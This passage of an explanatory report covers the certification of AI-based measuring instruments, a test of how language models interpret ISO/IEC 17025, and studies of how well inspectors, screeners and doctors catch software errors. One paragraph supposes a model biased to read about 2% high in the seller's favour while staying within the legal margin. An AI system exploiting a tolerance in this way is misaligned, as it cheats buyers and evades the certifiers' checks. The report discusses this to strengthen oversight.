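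The 2023 revision also allows a "dynamic module", software whose behaviour depends on device-specific parameters that may change during use, including through machine learning. The manufacturer must define these parameters in advance. D 31 introduces the "snapshot", a copy of the module at a particular moment, so that past readings can be explained. A snapshot can include the network's structure, its learned weights and the history of their changes. On Thiel's reading, a network may adjust its weights within limits that the manufacturer set and the certifier evaluated. Adding a layer may count as a substantial modification, which would require recertification.

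A snapshot works like an audit trail. An investigator can load it after a dispute and reproduce the reading, but it doesn't show how accurate the reading was. To find that out, somebody would have to test each new set of weights against reference standards, which means daily tests for a model that adjusts itself every night. Whether a change adjusts weights or adds a layer is also a poor guide to accuracy, since a small adjustment could ruin a model's performance on polished shafts. Thiel mentions a better criterion from EU guidance, which treats a change in performance as substantial if the original risk assessment didn't foresee it. But the owner has to keep measuring performance to notice such a change.

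These rules cover self-adapting measuring systems, which Thiel writes "currently do not exist" in legal metrology. Manufacturers train current AI modules during the design phase, and any later change requires recertification through the established update procedure. Thiel also expected WELMEC, the association of Europe's legal metrology authorities, to adopt the new OIML requirements soon. WELMEC's *Guide 7.2 Software Guide* (2026) takes many of its definitions from D 31, but its terminology chapter has no entry for "dynamic module" or "snapshot".

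WELMEC's guide is advisory and deals mainly with protecting an instrument from tampering and accidental changes. The examiner lists everything that needs protection, such as the software and the stored measurements, and checks the safeguards against a catalogue of possible attacks. The manufacturer either uses a solution that WELMEC already accepts or justifies its own with a risk assessment. The software must carry an identification, such as a version number or a checksum (a short code calculated from the file), that inspectors can check while the instrument is in service. For a frozen model, a checksum is strong evidence that the weights in the instrument are the ones the certifier tested, but it provides no evidence that they suit the parts the instrument is measuring today.

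A frozen model can become less accurate when the probe wears out, a supplier switches to a different steel, or a new lamp makes the shafts look brighter. Zeuner and Couvreur, in *Metrological AI Reliability Verification*, therefore call for verification before first use and periodically afterwards. Scanning a reference block again with the current probe tests the probe, the settings and the model together, whereas rerunning the model on a stored scan shows only that the software is the same.

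Learning in service also carries a commercial risk. The law allows a meter a margin of error, say 2% either way. A model trained to favour the seller could read close to 2% high every time without exceeding that margin. Thiel notes that European law prohibits such exploitation and expects certifiers to detect it during conformity assessment. That seems plausible for a frozen model, but if a model developed this bias in service, the certifiers would have examined only an earlier version without it.

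### Language models and the ISO/IEC 17025 test

Even an unchanged language model can give different answers to the same question, because it normally picks each word partly at random. Users can often reduce the randomness, but the answer may still change when they rephrase the question or the vendor replaces the model.

Metrologists deal with varying readings by repeating the measurement and reporting the spread. But repetition does not help with an error that occurs in every run, and it lets people choose the answer they prefer. If a model wrongly judges a certain test report compliant in 10% of runs, someone who asks three times and accepts any "compliant" answer has a 27% chance of getting the wrong result. A laboratory would have to fix the number of runs and the rule for combining the answers before it sees any of them.

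Diego Uribe, a laboratory assessor and consultant, tested how well language models interpret the laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025. He published the test in a special issue on AI of the International Accreditation Service's *International Journal of Conformity Assessment* (2025). He compared Meta AI, the free version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and L-Squad, a version of ChatGPT that he had set up with the standard and related guidance. He wrote 40 questions, 35 on explicit requirements and five that required an inference. Five specialists answered them, and the majority answer counted as correct. The tools also had to justify their answers to five of the questions, for up to two extra points each, so the maximum score was 50.

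| Tool | Correct answers (of 40) | Justifications (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-Squad | 34 | 8 | 84% |
| Meta AI | 33 | 6 | 78% |
| ChatGPT, free version | 31 | 4 | 70% |
| ChatGPT o1 | 32 | 2 | 68% |

Uribe attributes L-Squad's lead to its customisation, but his analysis found no statistically significant difference between the tools' average scores (p = 0.533). He was also testing his own product, and the journal had suspended peer review for the issue. The tools' justifications are more informative than their ranking. All four tools got four of the five inference questions right, but o1 earned only two of the ten points for its justifications. An assessor who saw only the answers would have rated o1 as highly as the others.

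The tools gave identical answers to 31 of the 40 questions. This agreement is weak evidence that those answers are right, because language models learn from similar texts and can make the same mistakes, and three of the four tools came from one company. Uribe reports no repeat runs, so we don't know how much the scores would change if the test were repeated. Newer models have since overtaken all four and would probably score higher, but a test of them would need repeat runs and an independent examiner before a laboratory could rely on it. Uribe concludes that specialists must still review the output.

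### Uses that can meet the requirements now

The strongest candidate for traceability is a frozen model that measures one quantity on a narrow range of parts, like the camera system that measures steel shafts. Reference shafts are cheap, so the laboratory can calibrate the whole system, state a separate uncertainty for each surface, base the guard band on that uncertainty and decline to measure parts outside the tested range. The system's results would then be fully traceable, even if nobody could explain how the network finds an edge.

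Crack depth is harder, mainly because finding each true value means destroying a weld, and an artificial notch may reflect sound differently from a real crack. An inspection body could still report AI depths with a defensible uncertainty if it had enough cracks of known depth. That uncertainty might be so large that a cautious decision rule would reject most welds with a measurable crack, but the inspection body would at least know whether the AI is accurate enough for the job.

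Software that only detects flaws must be qualified on specimens of known size, a requirement that software at Ringhals has met. The inspection body should then report the finding with the flaw size and detection rate that the qualification supports. It shouldn't present the model's "97% crack" as the probability that the weld has a crack, at least until a test on similar welds has shown that such percentages are accurate for both cracks and harmless signals.

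A language model can look up clauses, draft text or extract numbers for someone to check, but its output is a poor basis for a measured value. When a report needs a calculation, the laboratory can have the model pass the numbers to ordinary software, which gives the same result every time and can be validated once by a technician. Models that learn continuously are the furthest from meeting the requirements. Their owners can still make use of new data by collecting it in service, training a new version offline and testing that version against reference standards before it replaces the old one.

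Metrology institutes are working on broader answers. The task group that Wright chairs includes NIST, according to BIPM's *FORUM-MD ad hoc Task Group on Secure and Trustworthy AI (FORUM-MD-TG-AI)*. It belongs to a forum whose chair is from PTB, according to Rourke's *Report from the CIPM Forum on Metrology and Digitalization (FORUM-MD)* (2026). Until the institutes agree on a method for single readings, a laboratory has to establish the uncertainty of its own system with its own reference parts.

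## Whether inspectors catch the machine's errors

Even a qualified model with a carefully measured error rate will sometimes miss a crack or report the wrong depth, and the person who reviews its output is supposed to catch these errors. In studies, people have caught anywhere from less than half of the machine's errors to nearly all of them. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether they could have found the problem without the machine.

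### Students in a simulated cockpit

The best-known laboratory result comes from a flight simulation in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people who had a computerised monitor with people who had only the instruments. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had software that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the software could be wrong and that the other instruments never were.

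The software failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the software noticed 59% of those six on average, while students without it noticed 97%. The software gave a wrong instruction on another six events, and the students using it followed about four of the six, although the instruments contradicted them.

The students underestimated the software, guessing on average that it announced 81% of the events when it announced 94%. Evidently, people can doubt a machine and still not check it.

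The software still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, because they did much better on the 88 events that the software handled correctly. If they had behaved the same way with a less accurate aid, the benefit would have disappeared once the aid was wrong on about one event in five. But this calculation gives every event the same weight, and an inspection body would not accept one more missed crack in return for one more correctly dismissed echo.

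### NDT trainees and a faulty software report

For her dissertation, Bertović ran a study closer to weld inspection. She recruited 70 NDT trainees who understood the field but had never evaluated scan data, and gave them half an hour of training. The task used eddy-current testing, in which a coil induces electric currents in the metal and a flaw disturbs them.

Each trainee received seven images of welds containing 36 real flaws. The welds came from a project to dispose of spent nuclear fuel in copper canisters, and the manufacturer had produced the flaws deliberately. The trainees also received a report, supposedly compiled by evaluation software, that listed the flaws and their sizes. Bertović had prepared the report and planted seven errors in it. It left out three flaws, gave the wrong size for two, and listed two that didn't exist. The trainees had to check the whole report against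 the images by zooming in on each indication and measuring it.

Half of the trainees read that the software was almost always correct, and the other half read that it was not always correct. The wording did not affect how they rated the software afterwards, so Bertović analysed the two groups together. She excluded two people who had changed nearly every size, which left 68.

| Type of error | In the software's report | Planted errors the average trainee accepted | In the average trainee's final report |
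|---|---|---|---|
| Missed flaw | 3 | 1.75 | 2.06 |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 | 4.82 |
| False alarm | 2 | 1.07 | 1.47 |
| Total | 7 | 3.79 | 8.35 |

Trainees accepted an average of 3.8 of the seven planted errors, or 54%, though Bertović calls this almost half. Every trainee accepted at least one.

Screen recordings of 44 trainees show that about 57% zoomed in on every indication and only 39% measured every one, although the procedure required both. Trainees who accepted two or three of the missed flaws had zoomed in and measured less often than the rest. Skipping steps may well have caused their errors, but the correlation doesn't prove it, because less able or less interested trainees might both skip steps and overlook flaws. Bertović also notes that people sometimes look at contradictory evidence without taking it in. This may be why trainees who accepted more wrong sizes and false alarms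 had zoomed in less often but had not measured less often.

Trainees who spotted one of the software's errors among the first seven indications accepted 2.9 of the seven errors on average, compared with 4.1 for those who spotted one later. Spotting an error early may have made these trainees more careful, or they may have spotted it early because they were already more careful.

### Changing correct results

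The last column of the table shows that the trainees' checks reduced the number of missed flaws in the report but, more surprisingly, increased the total number of errors, because the trainees replaced correct sizes with wrong ones. About 71% of the trainees changed at least one correct size, and 15% changed at least one correct detection. The share of detected flaws with the right size fell from 94% to 86%.

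Sixty percent of trainees accepted at least two planted errors and also spoiled correct results. The number of planted errors a trainee accepted had almost no correlation with the number of correct results they spoiled (r = –0.09), which doesn't fit the idea that some trainees trusted the software too much and others too little. An employer who only urged such people to be more sceptical could easily end up with more wrong sizes and just as many missed flaws.

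Bertović calls the changes disuse, but she doubts that distrust of the software caused them. The trainees may have misapplied the sizing rule or entered a value in the wrong row of a spreadsheet. Another of her experiments supports this explanation. In it, 29 people, mostly trainees, read ultrasonic images without any report to check and got five or six sizes wrong on average, about as many as the trainees who could see the software's sizes. People at this level probably just measured badly. The client gets a wrong crack depth either way, but the remedy would be practice in measuring, and lessons about trust would do little.

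The experiment had no group that worked on the same images without the software's report, so it measures how many errors people accept but not how many the software caused. The people who read ultrasonic images alone missed about one flaw in 37, which suggests that trainees can find most flaws unaided. But those images came from a different method, and the three flaws that Bertović removed from the report may have been easier or harder to see than average.

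### Checking another inspector

Bertović also had people check the work of a supposed human inspector. The 55 participants were mostly trainees, with some trainers and researchers. They received 20 ultrasonic images with 37 flaws, along with the inspector's report, which Bertović had again made up. The participants missed fewer flaws than the inspector had and reported fewer false ones, but they ended up with as many wrong sizes.

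The two experiments don't show that people check a colleague more critically than they check software, because about a third of the inspector's work was wrong, compared with roughly a fifth of the software's. The inspector's report contained 13 errors, although Bertović had meant to plant only nine. She found out afterwards that some of the reference sizes from the original inspection were incorrect, which turned several supposedly correct entries into errors. Half of the participants read that the inspector had many years of experience, but this made no difference, probably because they could see how poor his report was. On average they rated their own work above his.

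The methods, the images and the mix of errors also differed, and neither experiment had a control group. A proper comparison would give one report to two groups and tell only one of them that software had written it. The outcomes are more alike than they first appear, because according to Bertović's figures, people reduced the number of missed flaws in both experiments but did not reduce the number of wrong sizes in either.

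The 29 people who read images alone also took part in a test of social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when working with others. They did the task twice, once believing they worked alone and once believing a partner would continue after them. They did equally well both times. This is mildly reassuring for inspection bodies that have every result reviewed, although people who do the same task twice within two hours may repeat what they did before.

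### Factory workers and circuit boards

Experienced workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland caught far more of the machine's errors. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) analysed results from 48 employees with an average of nearly 14 years' experience. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had a missing, wrong or faulty component. Next to each image, they saw a picture of a good board and an AI score from 0 to 100. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. Half also saw a heat map, a coloured overlay marking where the AI had identified a possible defect.

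With the cut-off at 90, the AI alone found 92.9% of the defective boards. The published rates imply that it made about five errors in 200 images (two missed defects and three false alarms). Workers with only the score overruled 86.4% of these errors, and workers with the heat map overruled 96.9%.

The first group caught most of the AI's errors but still did worse than the AI alone. They also overruled 6.5% of its correct calls. Because nearly all of its calls were correct, this added about 13 errors per worker, while their corrections removed only about four. They found 82% of the defective boards, compared with the AI's 93%.

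Workers with the heat map overruled only 1.4% of the AI's correct calls and made about three errors in 200 images, compared with the AI's five. Nearly three quarters of them were more accurate than the AI by a measure that gives defective and good boards equal weight. Yet on average they found 93.0% of the defective boards, almost exactly as many as the AI did alone, so they must have caught nearly all the defects it missed and wrongly approved about as many that it had correctly marked. With their check, the factory would scrap fewer good boards, but about as many defective ones would get through.

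These results are evidence against the sceptics' premise that reviewers cannot reliably detect the machine's errors, at least when the defect is visible and a picture of a good board is next to it. But all the workers saw the same 200 images, so the 86% and 97% describe how people handled only about five boards that the machine got wrong, and other errors might have been harder to spot. There was also no group without AI, so nobody can tell how many defects the score led people to overlook.

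Senoner and colleagues also excluded two employees who had approved every board, which they classed as obvious misbehaviour. That is reasonable in a study of heat maps, and the advantage of the heat maps remained when they included the two employees. But an inspection body that wants to know how well review works has to count employees who approve everything.

### Airport screeners

Airport security screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, often with software that draws a red frame around anything that could be explosive. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports a simulation that tested 122 screeners with three versions of such software. Hügli described the results in issue 25 of *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a Swiss research centre for aviation security.

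One version resembled the equipment then in use at airports. It flagged 86% of the explosives and 20% of the harmless bags. The other two each flagged only 5% of the harmless bags, but they also flagged fewer of the explosives (60% and 21%).

Screeners could find most complete bombs without the software's help, but they needed it to find bare explosives. A complete bomb has wires, a battery and a detonator, which trained screeners recognise. They found between 79% and 88% of these bombs whichever version of the software they had. One version flagged only 21% of them. Even if screeners accepted every correct alarm from that version, they must have found about 73% of the bombs it left unmarked. A bare explosive lacks the other parts and looks like any harmless organic lump.

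Screeners still often disregarded the software. With the version that resembled real equipment, they ignored about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives, and so found fewer of these explosives than the software did alone. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, because people who have seen many false alarms stop taking alarms seriously. Only about 30% of this version's alarms were real, and screeners acted on 28% of all its alarms. When half of the alarms were real, they acted on 48%. They acted on real alarms more often than on false ones and cleared most of the false ones, which keeps the queue moving.

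The same team later tested an arrangement that many airports want, in which passengers leave laptops and other devices in their bags. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, analysed how well 98 professional screeners found weapons and bombs built into electronic devices. The software flagged 75% of the bombs and 9% of everything else. It helped screeners find more bombs when the devices lay separately in a tray. When the devices stayed in the bag, screeners ignored many correct alarms and missed many bombs. They also missed most of the bombs that the software hadn't flagged.

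Huegli and colleagues attribute these last misses to over-reliance on the software. That is plausible but hard to prove, because an explosive that software can't detect may also be difficult for people to detect. A group without the software would help separate the two explanations, but the study included one only for devices in trays. Whatever the cause, the screeners, like Bertović's trainees, let some of the machine's misses through and rejected some of its correct findings.

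### Comparing these tasks with weld inspection

Reading a weld scan is probably more like looking for bare explosives than looking for a missing component. A crack that a good model misses is likely to return a weak or unusual signal, and the inspector has no image of the same weld without the crack for comparison. The factory's 97% is therefore a doubtful guide to how many missed cracks an inspector would find. An error in size may be easier to catch, provided the inspector actually takes a measurement and does it well.

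The cry-wolf effect is a serious possibility in NDT because real flaws are rare. The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the target is as well as on the software. Even with the fake threat images and dummy bombs that airports use to test screeners, only 1% to 2% of images show an explosive. At that rate, if software flags 86% of explosives and 20% of harmless bags, only 4% to 8% of its alarms are correct. In PNNL's tests on mockups full of flaws, 44% of the indications from Trueflaw's software were correct, and the figure would be far lower in a working reactor. If analysts respond to alarms as the screeners did, some of them will start dismissing flagged signals too quickly.

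Analysts may do better than the screeners, who had to judge whole bags in quick succession. The analyst in EPRI's trial spent four hours on about 5% of one reactor head's data. Qualification also tests whether candidates recognise flagged flaws, although they may perform better in an exam than on the job.

Studies of the newest NDT software don't settle whether inspectors catch its errors. Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues (2025), in *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, compare several ways of dividing the work between AI and inspectors of carbon-fibre parts. Their main results are about the software, a combination of models that found 36 manufactured defects in two parts and took about a minute and a half on the slower one. They also cite a comparison in which an AI model found every defect while three human operators raised more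 false alarms. Such comparisons can show whether the AI or the human operators perform better, but not what happens when one checks the other's work. On that question, they cite earlier work in which NDT operators both accepted wrong results and rejected correct ones.

### What carries over to certification work

Greater experience doesn't necessarily make people better at noticing that a machine has missed something, though qualified analysts would surely measure more accurately and recognise more flaws than Bertović's participants, who were trainees. Bertović cites a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers in which the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice events that the automation had failed to report. The airport screeners, who were trained and certified, missed most of the explosives that the software left unmarked.

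Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they should be in practice. About 18% of the findings in Bertović's software report were wrong, and every trainee met the first error within the first ten indications. A model that has found every flaw in a qualification test may be used for years before anyone discovers a crack it missed. Since trainees who noticed an error early accepted fewer errors, inspectors who have never seen the software fail might well accept more than 54% of its errors. The number of bad results that reach a certificate could still be small, because such a model would make few errors.

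Real flaws were also over-represented. The trainees' seven welds contained 36 flaws, and 14% of the circuit boards were defective. Finding something every few minutes gives people a reason to keep looking, and an analyst reading data from a reactor head with no flaws lacks that reason.

The sessions were short as well. Bertović's lasted up to two hours, including training, and the factory workers had 35 minutes. Neither experiment tested how well people check the software towards the end of a night shift or after years of use. Longer exposure would probably lower the share of errors they catch, but these experiments don't show by how much.

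The effect of anonymity is harder to judge. Inspectors sign their reports, but Bertović promised her participants that nobody would learn their individual results. She did so because experienced inspectors in an earlier study, afraid that their superiors would see how they had done, spent hours on an area they would normally finish much faster. They returned to their usual pace once the researchers assured them of anonymity. Anonymous results are therefore a better guide to routine work than results from people who know they are being assessed, but they don't reflect any extra care inspectors take when they have to sign their reports.

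The closest evidence on whether accountability makes inspectors more careful is a study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, and it is ambiguous. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to make pilots feel accountable, it had no significant effect on performance. Perhaps conscientious people both feel accountable and check more, in which case asking for a signature wouldn't make a careless inspector careful.

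None of these studies tested certification reviewers, so they didn't measure how many AI errors such reviewers catch. Everyone in the experiments could see the images or the instruments, but a reviewer at a certification body may see only the inspection report. Even a careful reviewer can't find a crack that the report leaves out. Practitioners outside the nuclear industry told Bertović in 2014 that even a supervisor who checks an inspector's finding usually looks only at the reporting sheet.

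Reviewers are better able to catch gaps in the file, such as a crack depth reported without an uncertainty. To find out how often they do, researchers would have to plant such errors in full certification files and mix those files into working reviewers' ordinary cases.

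## Whether doctors and forensic examiners catch the machine's errors

Medical researchers have run experiments much like this one. A radiologist who reads a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, has a job similar to a weld inspector's: both are qualified to search instrument data for something small, rare and dangerous, and they often do so with marks from software displayed. In medicine, a tissue sample or a later examination usually provides the correct answer, so researchers can score both the expert and the machine against it. They can do the same with fingerprint examiners by using prints from a known source.

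### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The classic experiment grew out of a British trial in which 50 readers judged 180 sets of mammograms with and without R2 ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) program that marks suspicious areas. The marks made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled for further tests. But the program had missed too few cancers to show what readers do when it fails. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, therefore put together a harder set of 60 cases, half of them with cancer. The program had marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly, put marks only in the wrong places on 11, and left nine unmarked.

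Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the program's marks. Nobody told them that the program would do much worse than before. They recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% in the trial. To find out whether the cases were simply difficult, the researchers then showed them without the marks to 19 other readers, who recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

| What the program did with the cancer | Recalled by readers with the marks | Recalled by readers without them | Difference |
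|---|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly | 81% | 90% | 9 points |
| Marked only other areas | 53% | 66% | 13 points |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% | 25 points |

The researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with the marks did slightly worse even on correctly marked cancers and cleared more of the healthy women, so they may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance accounts for nine points on all cancers, about 16 points of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers remain unexplained. This estimate is rough, since the nine-point difference could itself be due to chance, but it suggests that the missing marks caused much of the gap.

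Experienced readers who knew where to look judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. With those six excluded, readers with the marks recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, and readers without them recalled 54%.

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Some readers may have searched an unmarked image less thoroughly. Others may have noticed something ambiguous and taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless, although the makers intended the program only to show readers where to look.

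Readers can reasonably be reassured when a program leaves an image unmarked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 women in 10,000 have cancer, and that a program marks 90% of the cancers and 75% of the healthy cases. A mark then raises the chance of cancer only from 1% to 1.2%, because 7,425 healthy women also get one. The lack of a mark lowers it to 0.4%. Readers who learn from experience that an unmarked image probably shows no cancer are right, as long as the program keeps missing only one cancer in ten. In the experiment, the program failed on two cancers in three, and the readers had no warning.

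They don't seem to have noticed, either. Only ten filled in the questionnaire afterwards, but five of those found the marks more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting. An inspection body that asked its inspectors which software they preferred could easily choose a program that makes fewer distracting marks but misses more cracks.

### Experience, and a test with current software

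More experienced radiologists resist wrong advice better, but still far from reliably. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

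Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for the moderately experienced and 46% for the very experienced. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the image was.

These figures compare images with right and wrong advice, so they don't show how often the same radiologists would have been correct about the 12 images without advice. Choosing the wrong category also isn't always as serious as missing a cancer. Even so, the radiologists were far less accurate when the advice was wrong, and it is unlikely that the 12 images were that much harder.

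The latest test, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases alone and then again with the AI six weeks later. Forty of the cases were cancers, including 14 chosen because the AI missed them. On those 14, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

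However, on 14 healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one case in which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on their own. Only two did with the AI, although it had placed three marks on the images. Those marks had scores of 10 to 35 out of 100, and perhaps readers took the low scores as reassurance. If so, weld inspectors might dismiss a real crack because the software marked it with low confidence.

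The readers recalled fewer people in both groups of cases, much like the readers with marks in 2004. Since everybody read the images without the AI first, some of the change might come from seeing them again. This seems unlikely to explain a drop of 32 percentage points, but the researchers could have ruled it out by having half the readers start with the AI.

They also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. In the column *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane concludes that the visual search itself contracted. This conclusion relies heavily on a small difference, less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Many readers may have looked about as carefully with the AI as without it but judged what they saw differently.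 For an inspection body, proof that an inspector opened every scan, or even looked at every part of it, is therefore weak evidence that the software didn't sway the result.

### Being pulled towards a wrong number

Like crack depth, the tumour cell percentage is a numerical measurement. It is the share of cells in a tissue sample that belong to the tumour. Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist's estimate is too high, the test may wrongly come back negative and lead to the wrong treatment. Counting the cells would be more accurate, but it takes so long that pathologists normally estimate by eye, and their estimates vary a lot.

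In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 specialists, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The specialists worked alone first and then, two weeks later, with advice from an AI system. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers used a real model's estimates, without adding errors. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the rest.

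The advice reduced the specialists' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But it also led some specialists to abandon correct judgements. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, a specialist whose unaided estimate had been on the right side of the 25% limit moved to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. The AI corrected a specialist's mistake in only 29.

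A verdict depends only on which side of the limit an estimate falls, so the average error can fall even when more verdicts change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Correcting an estimate from 80% to 65% reduces the average error but leaves the verdict unchanged, while a smaller shift across the limit, from 27% to 24%, changes it. An inspection body that tested its software only by the average error in crack depth could miss the same problem near its 5 mm limit.

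The 38 cases are 7% of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The share must be higher among cases where the specialist was initially right and the AI was wrong. For example, if the AI's estimate had been on the wrong side of the limit for four of the 20 images, there would have been at most 112 such cases, and the specialists would have deferred to the AI in at least a third of them.

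Most of the AI's influence was less obvious than a change of verdict. In a second analysis of the same data, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, worked out how closely the final estimates followed the specialists' own first estimates and the AI's. Apart from a constant and differences between individuals, they found

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate.

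The specialists had moved nearly halfway towards the machine's answer. Suppose a weld inspector did the same. Working alone, the inspector would measure a crack at 5.3 mm, but the software gives 4.6 mm. Moving 44% of the way towards the software's figure gives 5.3 − 0.44 × 0.7 = 4.99 mm, and the weld passes. The inspector could honestly say they rejected the software's figure, but the weld would have failed without it.

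Moving towards another estimate can reduce error. If two estimates have independent errors of the same typical size, their average has a typical error about 30% smaller than either. A weight of 0.44 would be close to ideal if the AI were slightly less accurate than the specialist. But the specialists also moved towards the AI when its estimate was worse than their own, though not as far. They evidently recognised some of the bad advice and discounted it, but not enough.

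The 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence, because no group made both estimates without AI. People who look at an image a second time will change some estimates, and some of those changes will be towards the truth and therefore towards a reasonably accurate AI's answer, even if they haven't seen it. Experts often change their minds. In the British mammography trial, Alberdi and colleagues found that readers made different decisions on the same case about 28% of the time when they saw it with and without the software. The participants would therefore probably have abandoned some of the 38 judgements without seeing the AI's answer.

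Time pressure made the specialists rely on the AI more. The weight they gave its estimates rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, but the number of abandoned judgements was 19 in each condition. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes the bias more severe. With only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, the difference could easily be due to chance. A ten-second countdown also poorly reproduces the pressure of a long shift with too many samples.

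More experienced specialists relied on the AI less, as did those who had felt confident in their unaided estimates. The researchers point out that these specialists may also ignore good advice. Only two of the 28 had less than five years' experience, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

The reference values may also contain errors. At least one pathologist had checked the cell labels, but pathologists disagree about individual cells. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes the same difficulty with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The diagnosis requires at least 10% of the marrow cells to be of a certain type, and experienced doctors can disagree about which cells qualify. Some of the "errors" in the tumour study may be reasonable disagreements. A laboratory that cuts up a weld to measure a crack gets a more reliable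 reference value.

If an inspector confirms a depth after seeing the software's figure, the confirmation isn't an independent measurement. Even if the two depths agree within 0.2 mm, the inspector may have adjusted their reading towards the software's. A laboratory that used this agreement to justify a smaller uncertainty would be overconfident. It should instead determine the error of the depths that inspectors report after seeing the software's figure, since those depths go on the certificate.

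### The order of a fingerprint list

Software can influence an expert even without giving a verdict or number. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, a program compares it with a database and returns a ranked list of similar prints. An examiner then decides whether any of them comes from the same finger. The program has thus prescreened the prints, and its ranking suggests where to look first.

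In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether the ranking affects examiners' findings. They added 3,680 lists of 15 prints each to the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the matching print. The position affected how often examiners missed the match, either by ruling it out or by calling the comparison inconclusive. When examiners declared a false match, they were more likely to choose a print near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down.

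A print's place on the list doesn't change its ridges, so it shouldn't affect the comparison. But a good program usually puts the right print near the top, so examiners who concentrate on the first few candidates save time and lose little accuracy. As with the unmarked mammograms, a habit that normally works well led people to make mistakes where the software was wrong. The experiment is unusually realistic because it took place within routine casework.

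Inspection software could have the same effect if it sorted flagged signals by their estimated likelihood of being cracks. An analyst working through several hundred signals would probably give the last ones less attention, including any real crack the software had ranked low.

### Results in routine screening

Like the industrial experiments, all of these studies except the fingerprint one included far more machine errors than people would meet at work, so they can't show whether patients are better off with the software. Researchers have to compare whole screening programmes with and without the software to find that out, and the recent results are mostly favourable.

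The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening. AI also reduced the radiologists' readings by 44%, and false alarms were about as common in both groups.

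Finding more cancers doesn't prove that a programme misses fewer dangerous ones. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* explains that a trial in a real clinic can't count its misses directly, because an overlooked cancer is discovered only if a later scan shows it or the woman develops symptoms. The Swedish researchers therefore also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. In results published in 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that screening with AI wasn't substantially worse.

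A German study of about 460,000 women had a similar result. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when radiologists used AI and 5.7 when they didn't. The radiologists chose when to use it, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial, although the researchers adjusted for known differences. Unlike the older program, the software prompted radiologists to look again if they had judged a mammogram normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious.

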